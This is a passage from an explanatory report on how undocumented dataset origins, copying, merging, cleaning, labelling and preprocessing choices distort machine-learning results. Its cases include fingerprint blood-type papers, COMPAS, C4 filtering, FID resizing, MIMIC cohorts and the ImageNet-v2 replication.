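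The second case came to light in November 2026. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers since 2023 that claimed AI can read a person's blood type from a fingerprint, some with reported accuracy above 90%. Lars Kooijman, an engineer, and Stephanie Summersby, a psychologist, noticed that the papers' images came from Kaggle and set out to find the original source.

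They used hashing, which computes a short code from a file's contents, so two files with the same code are almost certainly identical. More than 6,000 of the images matched files in the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset (SOCOFing), a 2018 collection of 6,000 prints from 600 people in Africa. The Taiwanese newspaper article *AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄* (自由時報, 2026) adds that SOCOFing lists the sex, hand and finger for each print, but no blood types. One of the dataset's makers confirmed that the team had never recorded any.

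Somebody apparently used a clustering program, which groups images by how similar they look, to divide the fingerprints into eight groups, then named each group after one of the eight common blood types. Some of the file names still contained the word "Cluster". Labels derived from the images would explain the high accuracy, because another program could recover them from the images and do just as well on held-back test images as on the training images. A study of 224 people in India who had given both fingerprints and blood samples found no relationship between fingerprints and blood type.

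Kaggle removed seven of the datasets. Phelan (2026), in *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data*, reports that Elsevier and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers are examining the papers. A lead author of one paper said his team, which had taken no fingerprints and tested no blood, had used the data "in good faith" and had not known they were wrong.

Kooijman and Summersby could refute the labels because SOCOFing's makers had published what they collected and could still answer questions about it. Gibson and colleagues had no original to compare the stroke and diabetes tables with, so they could only call them "unverifiable".

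### What copying and merging remove

The fingerprint images reached the later researchers intact, but their description did not. This can happen whenever people share data by copying files. Medical images used to be proprietary, but are now widely available on platforms where users can upload anything. A user who copies a collection there typically downloads the images and reposts them on a new, blank page, without the original description of the patients, the licence or the known faults. If the makers later correct a label, the error remains in the copy. Dominy notes that datasets on such platforms often lack the documentation and quality control that medical research needs.

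Copies also make a small amount of evidence look like a lot. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that 60 of them had used one benchmark of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. All 60 dealt with detecting existing kidney disease, not predicting who would develop it. A reader who saw the benchmark and its copy under different names could mistake matching results for independent confirmation.

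Merging can also bring the same image into a collection by two routes. Researchers learned this during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, when hospitals wanted programs that could recognise the disease in chest scans. Developers had few images, so they pooled whatever public collections they could find. In a 2021 review, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues called the results "Frankenstein datasets", meaning collections assembled from other collections and redistributed under a new name. A developer could then train a model on one collection and test it on another without realising that the second contained part of the first.

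Suppose a merged test set has 1,000 images, 400 of which were also in the training data. The model gets all 400 right because it was trained on them, and 70% of the other 600, which is 420. It therefore scores 82%, although it would achieve only 70% on new patients. The developer would have been able to spot the risk of overlap from a list of the merged sources. Comparing file hashes would also have revealed exact copies, but it may miss copies that someone has cropped or resized, because their hashes are different.

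The review also found a fault that a search for duplicates would not have caught. IEEE Spectrum reports that 62 of 415 studies passed two standard checklists for quality and reproducibility, but that none of the 62 produced a model fit for clinical use. Sixteen of them used images of children's lungs as the healthy comparison group without saying so, while the patients with COVID-19 were adults. A program could therefore separate the two groups by distinguishing children from adults. The people who collected the images knew the children's ages, but this information was lost somewhere between that hospital and the published papers.

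The TRIPOD+AI checklist was published after the pandemic's first wave of models, and authors are now more likely to have a standard form for reporting where their data came from. *Scientific Reports* and the PLOS journals have introduced policies against papers produced quickly from poor data, although PLOS itself published at least one of the models that Gibson and colleagues traced. Some authors now state what they could not check. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* used a public collection of X-rays without patient identifiers. The study removed duplicate files but warns that different X-rays of the same patient could still be on both sides of the split, which it calls "a fundamental threat to the validity" of its results.

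Researchers have continued to merge datasets. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covers 213 studies and finds that Kaggle collections were the most common source of data, at about 30.5%. Sixteen studies did not name their dataset. Many groups combined public collections, either to get more training images or to test a model on outside data. One popular Kaggle collection, known by its uploader's name, Nickparvar, merges two other collections with images from the website Figshare. Anyone who trains a model on the Figshare images and tests it on Nickparvar's collection risks repeating the mistake of 2020 by testing on images the model was trained on. In *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, Elzeki (April 2026) released 143,960 "patient records" from three Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular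 conditions. A user would have to trace all three datasets to their origins before assuming that the records describe real patients.

### Lost records inside organisations

All of these cases involve strangers who share files in public. Teams also lose track of data they collect themselves, as Sambasivan and colleagues found in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). They interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, mostly for high-stakes uses such as health care. The study introduced the term "data cascade" for a data problem that goes unnoticed at first and causes growing trouble in later stages.

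Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers grouped the causes under four headings:

| Cause of the cascade | Share of practitioners who reported it |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the physical world that the data did not reflect | 54.7% |
| Too little knowledge of the field of application | 43.4% |
| Conflicting incentives among the people involved | 32.1% |
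| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one person could report several causes. Poor documentation was the least common of the four, reported by 11 people (20.8%). Even so, one medical robotics project lost four months of collected data because metadata were missing and collaborators had changed the structure of the data without understanding the context.

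The figure may understate the role of documentation. A developer who doesn't know that a sensor was moved to a dustier place may blame the dust, when a note about the move would have let her correct for it. But the interviews record what people remembered and how they explained it, and the 53 participants, whom the researchers chose for their work in demanding settings, do not represent the whole profession. The study makes it hard to argue that missing records are the main problem with data in practice. Most of the practitioners had problems caused by conditions in the world or gaps in their own knowledge of the field, and better notes would have helped with only some of these.

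### Would a required record have stopped the bad data?

Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and data repositories require provenance reporting. The strong part of their case is that missing provenance allowed bad or unverifiable data to pass peer review more than a hundred times. When editors finally asked some of the authors where the data had come from, those authors had no answer. If the editors had required an answer before publication, they could have rejected the papers.

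Requiring authors to state the origin of their data is a limited safeguard, because some authors volunteered false ones. Two of the papers on the stroke data mentioned clinics in Bangladesh. Others credited clinical volunteers, electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization. Since these accounts of the same file conflict, most must be wrong. Barnett told Retraction Watch that most of the authors were "clearly lying", though some may have repeated an account they had read elsewhere. Either way, "clinics in Bangladesh" would satisfy a form that asks for the location of the centres.

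People who upload data can also supply false records. After the work on the stroke and diabetes tables, Gibson searched Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke" and soon found a paper in *Scientific Reports* that had used a Kaggle folder named "droopy" as training data. The folder supposedly shows the faces of stroke patients, and its creator describes it as 1,024 images of "different patients". It includes several pictures of Sylvester Stallone, one of them as Rambo, and many of people with Bell's palsy, a different condition that also makes one side of the face droop.

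Accurate warnings did not always help either. According to Code & Cure, one of the two tables that Gibson and colleagues examined carried a notice that it was for educational purposes only, but researchers still built clinical models from it. One author acknowledged that the origin of the data was unknown but still made clinical recommendations. In the autism case, Dominy's description of how the images were gathered comes from an information file that was available online, which gave anyone who read it enough reason not to use the dataset.

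The cases support checking datasets more than documenting them, and the two differ in who does the work. Felix Ritchie, a data governance researcher whom Dominy interviewed, wants a register of validated datasets. Medical experts would collect the data, an independent service would certify them, and journals would reject papers that used anything else. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada does something similar on a small scale, employing full-time staff to validate new data before adding them to its collection. Kaggle could hardly do the same for 550,000 uploads, but a journal editor has to ask about only one dataset at a time, and can request the name of a hospital that will confirm where the data came from.

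## How unrecorded cleaning, labelling and preprocessing choices change results

If a hospital confirms to a journal editor that it supplied the records in a dataset, the editor still does not know what the researchers did to the data before they trained a model. The researchers may have deleted rows, merged categories or filled in missing values, and any of these choices could have changed the result.

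Researchers have measured the effects of individual choices on tables, text, images and labels by changing one choice and keeping everything else the same. These experiments show how much a score can change, and so how little a reader can conclude from a score without knowing the choices behind it. They do not measure the benefit of recording those choices, because none of them compares people who had a record with people who did not.

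### What fairness papers report about their data

Fairness researchers study whether models treat some groups of people worse than others, and they usually test their methods on a few public tabular datasets. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined how 142 papers used 36 such datasets. They counted each paper's use of a dataset as one experiment, for a total of 280, of which 262 involved prediction.

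For each experiment, they searched the paper, its appendices and any code for the target, the features and the protected attributes. The target is what the model predicts, and the features are the columns it predicts from. The protected attributes are the characteristics, such as race or sex, that define the groups whose treatment the researchers compare.

| Item | Experiments in which a reader could not find it |
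|---|---|
| Target | 41 of 262 (16%) |
| Protected attributes | 23 of 262 (9%) |
| Features | 98 of 262 (37%), and in another 34 (13%) a reader would have to guess |
| Code for the analysis | 172 of 280 (61%) |

These papers date from 2014 to mid-2021. Simson and his co-authors also looked at papers from two conferences in 2023 and found mostly the same datasets and protected attributes still in use. They did not grade how well the newer papers described their data.

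A clearly described preprocessing choice can still be wrong. German Credit is a table of 1,000 people and their credit risk. Of 22 papers that used it, ten reported taking each person's sex from a column that does not contain that information. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have overlooked existing documentation of this problem. It distinguishes opacity, when a dataset is poorly documented, from sparsity, when the information exists but does not reach the people who need it. German Credit is a case of sparsity. Because the ten papers stated what they had done, Simson and colleagues could at least find the mistake.

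### Small groups in the COMPAS court data

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected its scores for people in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the resulting dataset has become one of the most popular in fairness research. It sorts people into six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other.

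Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that used the data, 59 of which gave enough detail to establish how race was handled. Only one of the 59 kept all six racial categories, and no other kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Researchers deleted some groups in 38 papers and merged groups in 20. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. The most common choice was to keep African-American and Caucasian defendants and delete everyone else.

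If a paper reports that a method reduces racial bias on COMPAS, the result probably covers only two racial groups, and readers can't apply it to the others. Merging small groups into larger ones is harder to notice than deleting them because everyone stays in the dataset. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of the 950 people in a large group and 40% of the 50 people in a small one. If a researcher merges the groups, the error rate is 11.5%, close to the large group's 10%.

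Researchers have practical reasons for removing small groups from a dataset. Many fairness methods can compare only two groups, and an error rate calculated from a few dozen people is unreliable. Simson et al. accept that there is no easy solution for small groups, and recommend reporting the uncertainty instead of removing the people.

Most of the COMPAS papers disclosed how they handled race, but nearly all of them still excluded small racial groups. Disclosure let later researchers count the exclusions but did not stop the practice from becoming normal.

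### One bank dataset used in seven ways

Simson and colleagues used the Bank Marketing dataset to test whether such choices change results. It records telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank offered customers a long-term deposit, and the model has to predict which customers accepted. The nine papers in the collection that had used this dataset differed in which of two versions they took, whether they compared customers by age, job or marital status, and how they divided ages into two groups. Together, they had used seven different combinations of these choices.

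The researchers trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven variants and ranked them once by accuracy and once by fairness. The accuracy measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of customers picked by the model who really accepted with the share of accepting customers the model picked. The fairness measure was the equalized odds difference, which Simson and his co-authors define as the gap between groups in the share of accepting customers the model picks. If a model picks 70% of the accepting customers in one group and 60% in the other, the gap is 10 points.

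The researchers then compared the rankings between variants, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.747 for the F1 score, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose similar models whichever variant she used. For fairness it was 0.04, and the second-fairest model in one variant was the second-least fair in another. The fairness rankings were also unstable when they repeated the test with algorithms designed to be fair.

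An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the models. Of 1,000 customers who accepted the deposit, 100 are under 25, 800 are between 25 and 59, and 100 are 60 or older. Model A finds 80% of the youngest group, 60% of the middle group and 40% of the oldest. Model B finds 55%, 60% and 55% of the same groups.

| How the researcher divides the ages | Gap for model A | Gap for model B | Fairer model |
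|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 against everyone else | 22 points | 4 points | B |
| 25 to 59 against everyone else | 0 points | 5 points | A |

Under the second division, model A's good results for young people cancel out its bad results for old people. A reader told only that the researcher "compared two age groups" cannot tell which model to prefer.

The figure of 0.04 needs careful interpretation because some of the seven variants compare customers by age and others by job or marital status. A model can treat older customers fairly but not unmarried ones, so it is correct for rankings to differ between these variants. Chance probably contributes too. Rankings were more stable for another fairness measure, which counts all customers rather than only those who accepted, and the researchers attribute this to the larger number of people behind each figure. Even so, readers told that a method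 was the fairest "on the Bank dataset" need to know which variant the researchers used.

### Deleting rows with missing values

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) warned in *FairPrep* that fairness studies were paying too little attention to data handling. They read the code behind a published comparison of fairness methods and found that it deleted every row with a missing value before the experiments began.

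Researchers use the Adult dataset, a table from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Of its 32,561 rows, 2,399 are missing at least one value. Native country is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people, and high earners make up 24% of the complete rows but only 14% of the incomplete ones. Deleting the incomplete rows therefore removes some groups at higher rates than others.

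Schelter and colleagues compared deletion with two ways of filling in missing values: inserting the column's most common value, and having a model predict the value from the rest of the row. Filling in the values raised accuracy very slightly but made no significant difference to disparate impact, which compares how often the model gives each group the favourable prediction. The two methods of filling them in performed about equally well.

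So this choice had little effect on the scores, at least for this table, in which only 7% of the rows were incomplete. It had a larger effect on which people the model could be used for. A study that deletes incomplete rows provides no evidence about people with incomplete records, but lenders and employers have to make decisions about them too. Once the researchers filled the gaps, the models classified these people accurately.

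### What a list of banned words removed from C4

Makers of web corpora delete far more data than makers of tables do. In 2019, researchers at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) to train language models, starting with one month of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) lists their cleaning rules. For example, they removed any page with a curly bracket, because it probably contained program code. They also removed any page with a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which other people had compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

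The researchers had therefore documented the rule and linked to the list. But they did not report which pages the rule had removed, and an outsider would have had to spend thousands of dollars running their scripts to find out. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built the corpus both with and without the word list and compared the two versions.

The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%. Those pages held 21% of the text, so they were much longer than average. A long page has more chances to contain a banned word. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

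Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were the kind of page the rule was meant to remove.

They also estimated which variety of English each page used, with a model that other researchers had trained on tweets and census data. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that a word can be an insult from one speaker and harmless from another, but the list removes pages containing it in either case.

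The word list does not fully explain how rare these varieties are in C4. African American English makes up only 0.07% of its pages. Without the list the share would have been about 0.11%, because the list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and a smaller share of pages overall. Other causes must matter more. One might be the language filter, which kept a page only if a program assigned at least a 99% probability that it was in English. Another might be the dialect model, which may be less accurate on web pages than on tweets.

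The effect on language models is less certain. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to handle text by and about minorities badly, but they did not train a model to test this. Raffel and colleagues compared training on filtered and unfiltered text, and the filtered text led to better results on all seven of their measures. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the score rose from 68.0 to 71.4. They switched all the filters on or off together, so the comparison doesn't show whether the word list helped. The benchmarks also don't separately measure how well a model handles African American English.

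The choice of text had a much larger effect in the same experiments. On one reading test, the model scored 25.8 after training on C4 and 50.9 after training on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with the same program and training procedure. Raffel and colleagues explain that the test takes many of its passages from fiction, which is what the book collection contains. Somebody who saw only the two scores might think the second model had a better design.

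Some later developers have reported more about what their filters do. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) states that the developers preferred to block too much rather than too little, and that their list of banned sites includes many harmless ones. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the developers discarded about half of all documents because they were not in English, 24% of the remainder for poor quality, and 12% as duplicates. Such figures show how much a filter removes, but finding out whose writing it removed takes an audit like the one of C4.

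### How resizing code changes the scores of image generators

A data-handling choice can also change a score when the model stays exactly the same. Researchers commonly judge programs that generate images by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. Lower is better. A network trained to recognise objects turns every image into a list of numbers. The FID compares the average of these lists (μ) and the way the numbers vary together (Σ) between the two sets:

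FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the distance between the averages, and the second grows as the patterns of variation differ. Two identical sets score 0.

The network accepts only images of 299 by 299 pixels, so researchers have to resize their images first. If an original is 1,024 pixels wide, each new pixel replaces more than three old ones in each direction. Good resizing code averages all the old pixels in that area. Some widely used code uses only the nearest few, which makes fine details such as hair and spectacles look jagged.

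Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how resizing affects the evaluation of StyleGAN2, a program that generates faces. They resized all the real photographs with the same careful method from PIL, an image-processing library, but varied the method for the generated faces.

| Code that resized the generated faces | FID |
|---|---|
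| PIL, same method as for the photographs | 2.98 |
| PIL, a different careful method | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow or PyTorch, default settings | 7.45 |
| Keeping the nearest pixel and ignoring the others | 10.67 |

Recent generators usually differ by less than 1 FID point on this collection of faces, so the choice of resizing code can matter more than the choice of generator. Real photographs resized with PyTorch's method had an FID of 4.36 when compared with the same photographs resized by PIL, which is a worse score than StyleGAN2's generated faces received.

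Most of the distortion comes from processing the real and generated images differently. Resizing both sets with PyTorch gave a score of 2.75, close to the original 2.98. A mismatch can easily happen in practice, because research groups share precomputed statistics for the real images, and others then process their generated images with different code. Researchers may not know they have made a choice, since it is a default setting in a software library.

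File formats have a similar effect. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as compressed JPEG files. Saving the generated images as JPEGs too improved their score from 4.00 to 3.48 (lower is better), although compression only removes information. Careless resizing of the training images can also produce a better score. Generators trained on faces shrunk by keeping only the nearest pixels scored 4.82, against 6.21 for those trained on carefully resized faces. The researchers suspect that careful resizing preserves more detail, which is harder to imitate, so the worse score may result from better training data.

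### How instructions and screens shape labels

The design of a labelling task can also affect the result. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* with 917 paid annotators and 3,000 tweets. Every annotator saw the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and the same examples. The researchers then randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, which differed only in how the questions appeared on the screen.

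In one version of the labelling task, annotators saw the questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen and ticked whatever applied. They marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. In another version, annotators went through up to 50 tweets looking only for hate speech, then through the same tweets again for offensive language. They marked 33.5% as hate speech. The share of tweets marked as offensive also varied, from 51.6% to 59.0%.

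The researchers trained a separate language model on the labels from each version. The models' scores differed less than the labels did. On labels from all five versions together, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on tweets with and without the label) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. But a platform that used the labels to estimate how much hate speech it hosts would get a figure a quarter higher with one screen design than with the other, and would have no independent way to tell which figure is right. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the usual design, because it needs the fewest clicks, and say that machine-learning research has paid little attention to the question.

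Written instructions can have a stronger effect, especially when people write the examples as well as label them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which people were paid to write questions after seeing a few samples. On average, 73% of a benchmark's samples followed a single pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions that people then wrote. In a set of questions about how long events last, every sample began with "how long", as did nearly 88% of the questions people wrote, although "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" would have worked as well.

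The pattern became much less common when the researchers collected new questions for two of the benchmarks without showing any samples. So the samples were at least partly responsible for the pattern, and it was not just the natural way to ask such questions.

This matters because the test questions follow the pattern as well. When trained on the full data, a smaller language model scored an average of 56.4 on test questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the others, while a larger model scored 54.8 and 53.4. The gap widened to 55.9 against 42.2 when the researchers trained the smaller model only on questions that followed the pattern. They could do this study because another team had collected the instructions from the benchmarks' makers. With the questions alone, they could have counted the repeated phrase but would not have known where it came from.

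### Whether a robust method would make the record unnecessary

One could object that a good method should not depend on such details. If a model's ranking falls sharply when someone groups ages differently, the method may be fragile, and the solution would be a better method rather than more documentation.

How much these choices change results depends partly on the model and how it is tuned. Schelter and colleagues tested two kinds of model on a table of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, with and without rescaling the columns to similar ranges. Without rescaling, logistic regression often did worse than guessing. Decision trees did equally well either way, because they only compare each value with a threshold. The same researchers found that careful tuning of a model's settings often made its fairness scores vary less, so poor tuning may have caused part of the instability in earlier studies.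 Larger language models were less sensitive to the patterns in annotation instructions. Standard tools also help. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu released a program that resizes every image in the same way, so two groups that use it can compare their scores without describing each step.

This kind of robustness works when the data-handling choices are different ways to reach the same answer, but some choices change the question. If the researchers deleted Asian defendants from both the training and the test data, no improvement to the model can show how it treats them. Choosing to compare customers by age rather than by marital status also changes the question. In the case of the generated faces, the model produced the same pictures every time and only the measurement changed, so the model could not have been more robust.

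A claim of robustness also needs evidence, which comes from repeating an experiment under the choices that other researchers have made. Simson and colleagues could do this for the bank data because nearly all of the nine papers described their handling of the protected attribute. The same test would have been impossible for the 98 experiments whose features nobody can identify, because researchers would not know which variants to try.

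## What happens when others try to rebuild a dataset or result

Someone who tries to rebuild a dataset from its description quickly notices omissions that a reader can easily miss, because every gap forces a decision. For example, if the description says "We excluded patients with missing data", a programmer has to decide whether one missing temperature is enough to exclude a patient.

A reproduction is an attempt to obtain a published dataset or result again from what its authors made available. If it fails, the description may be incomplete, or perhaps no description could have been good enough.

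### Patient groups from one hospital database

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the patient groups behind 38 experiments from 28 papers. All the experiments used MIMIC, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, to train models that predict which patients will die. Because they all used the same hospital's records, anyone who followed a paper's rules for including patients should have ended up with nearly the same group as the paper's.

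In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap was 11,767 patients.

| Patient group | Patients in the paper | Patients in the rebuilt group |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with more than six clinical notes | 10,202 | 21,969 |
| Patients with acute kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 |
| Patients with alcohol withdrawal | 3,054 | 1,985 |
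| A group that a PhD thesis describes in full | 10,066 | 10,696 |

These figures probably make the papers look better than they were. Johnson and his co-authors had already excluded two papers whose rules were too complex to follow. Only seven of the 38 groups matched exactly in size, and of these, four came from a ready-made file of 4,000 patients and three were random samples of a stated size.

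The rebuilt groups were usually too large, which suggests that the original researchers had removed patients without saying so. Johnson and colleagues found that many papers left out the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult, or how to count patients who returned to intensive care. Each can change the size of the group considerably. A model that uses the first 24 hours of measurements works best on patients who stayed at least that long, so its developers may drop everyone else and think this too obvious to mention. A patient who enters intensive care three times could appear as three rows or one.

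Some papers predicted deaths after patients had left the hospital. In one of them, 3.2% of patients died within 30 days of discharge, compared with 16.9% in the rebuilt group. Johnson and colleagues think the original researchers had excluded patients who died in the hospital. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 120 die in the hospital and another 35 die within 30 days of going home. The death rate is 15.5% (155 out of 1,000) if the researchers count all the patients, but about 4% (35 out of 880) if they count only those who left the hospital alive. A careful reader could have guessed that this paper left out hospital deaths, because it also reported that 10.8% of patients died in the hospital, which is more than 3.2%.

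Other descriptions were ambiguous. A "medical intensive care patient" can be someone in a medical unit bed or someone treated by the medical team, and in this hospital the two groups differ. Johnson and colleagues found precise rules such as "at least 1 heart rate observation" much more useful than a statement that the researchers had excluded patients with missing data.

The rebuilt group for the PhD thesis was one of the closest matches in size, with 6% more patients than the original. Johnson and colleagues attribute this close match to the thesis's length. But 17% of the patients in the original group died, compared with 6.4% in the rebuilt one. The two groups may contain different patients despite their similar size, or the researchers may have counted deaths differently.

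These differences make it hard to say which model is best. Johnson and colleagues trained two standard models on each rebuilt group, using simple measurements and no tuning. Logistic regression, the simpler model, did at least as well as the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. The score was the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A high score is easier to get when the group includes many patients who are obviously dying. The standard models may have done well because the published ones were poor, because the measurements were well chosen, or because the rebuilt groups were easier. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing who was in the original groups.

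Some of the mismatch comes from differences between database versions rather than from the papers. Many of the papers used MIMIC-II, while Johnson and colleagues rebuilt every group from its successor, MIMIC-III. The two versions take admission times from different hospital systems, which can move a patient across a length-of-stay limit. The team considers these differences minor. It did not contact the original researchers because it wanted to test what a reader could do with the paper alone.

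Only three of the 28 papers had public code. Since then, researchers have been able to share the code that selects the patients. The database's makers set up a public collection of such code, described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) presents a program that builds a whole patient group. By default, it takes each patient's first intensive-care stay if the patient was at least 15 and the stay lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. Researchers can change these limits through named settings. If a paper gives the program's version and settings, readers have far less to guess about how the patients were selected.

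Even when code is shared, researchers may choose different patients or clean their data differently. *MIMIC-Extract* replaces or removes medically impossible values, whereas another public program had that step switched off. Papers that use different programs can still report different results, but readers can compare the programs to find out why.

### A careful rebuild of ImageNet

The MIMIC papers left out rules that their authors could have written down. ImageNet is a harder case because its makers described their work well. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) chose to reproduce it partly because its creation process was "carefully documented". In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they tested whether image-recognition models that did well on the standard test photographs would do equally well on new ones collected in the same way.

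ImageNet's makers had searched the web for pictures of 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and thrones. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed each category. Recht and his co-authors followed the same steps. They took new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all the original test images, and limited the search to a similar period. They showed workers grids of 48 pictures, with instructions adapted from the original ones. They then selected ten pictures per category, checked them by hand, and released the 10,000 images as ImageNet-v2.

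Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, a loss that Recht and colleagues compare to about five years of progress in the field. Chance cannot explain drops this large, since with 10,000 images it would rarely move a score by more than one point.

One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test images. If so, the newest models should have gained little on the new images. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and the relationship between the two scores was close to a straight line:

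new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old test would score about 46% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% would score about 69%. The better model loses 11 points and the weaker one 14, whereas one would expect the better model to lose more if later models had mostly learned the quirks of the old test.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their pictures were slightly harder than the original test images. To check, they measured each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who pick it when asked to find a given category. If eight out of ten workers pick a picture as a goldfish, its selection frequency is 0.8. They had mixed some original test images into the grids shown to workers, so they could measure both sets in the same way. They then built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of Flickr pictures.

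| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten pictures with the highest frequency in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, and "Flickr photographs that workers confirmed" would accurately describe any of them. Yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest version and the hardest. That is about as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding the oldest and weakest design.

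### How noisy matching made the new images harder

The results in the table are puzzling because the matched version had an average selection frequency of 0.73, slightly above the original images' 0.71, so its pictures should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had gone wrong because it relied on votes from about ten workers per picture, which give only a rough estimate of selection frequency.

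An example with coins illustrates the problem. One pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and tries to match the piles by keeping only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,000. The fair coins that remain have the same record as the trick coins, but if they are flipped again, only about half will land heads.

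Most pictures that a Flickr search returns are poor examples of the category, so a Flickr picture with a high score is more likely than an original ImageNet picture to have got its score through lucky votes. When Recht and colleagues paired a Flickr picture with an ImageNet picture that had the same score, the Flickr picture was on average harder to recognise.

Engstrom and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A picture's true selection frequency, *s*, is the share of all possible workers who would pick it. They assume that *s* follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in the original test set. A Beta(α, β) distribution is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with an average of α/(α+β). Under these assumptions, a picture's chance of entering the original set is proportional to *s*, so a picture with *s* = 0.8 is twice as likely to get in as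 one with *s* = 0.4.

The person rebuilding the set cannot see *s*. She sees only that *k* out of *n* workers picked the picture, and she accepts it according to how much more common that score is in the original set than in the pool. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among pool pictures with *k* votes, the average true frequency is (α+*k*)/(α+β+*n*). Her chance of accepting a picture is proportional to this.
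2. A picture with true frequency *s* gets *ns* votes on average, so its average chance of acceptance is proportional to α + *ns*.
3. The part *ns* favours good pictures exactly as the original set does. The part α is the same for every picture, so it lets in a random sample of the pool.

After scaling the two parts so that they add up to one, the rebuilt set is a mixture:

rebuilt set = *n*/(*n*+α+β) × intended distribution + (α+β)/(*n*+α+β) × Flickr pool

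With ten workers and α = β = 2, the intended distribution has a weight of 10/14, or about 71%. The other 29% is equivalent to pictures drawn from the pool without selection. The true frequency averages 0.60 in the intended distribution and 0.50 in the pool, so it averages about 0.57 in the rebuilt set. The votes she used to choose the pictures would still average 0.60, so she can discover the shortfall only by asking new workers. Using more workers for the selection would reduce the shortfall, since the weight rises to 91% with 40 of them, but no finite number would remove it completely.

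Real pictures do not follow these exact curves, so Engstrom and his co-authors measured the effect directly. They asked 40 new workers about every picture in ImageNet-v2 and a sample of the original images. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder, although they had seemed slightly easier. The team also repeated the matching with the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected. When they used five votes per picture instead of ten, the loss in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the model predicts.

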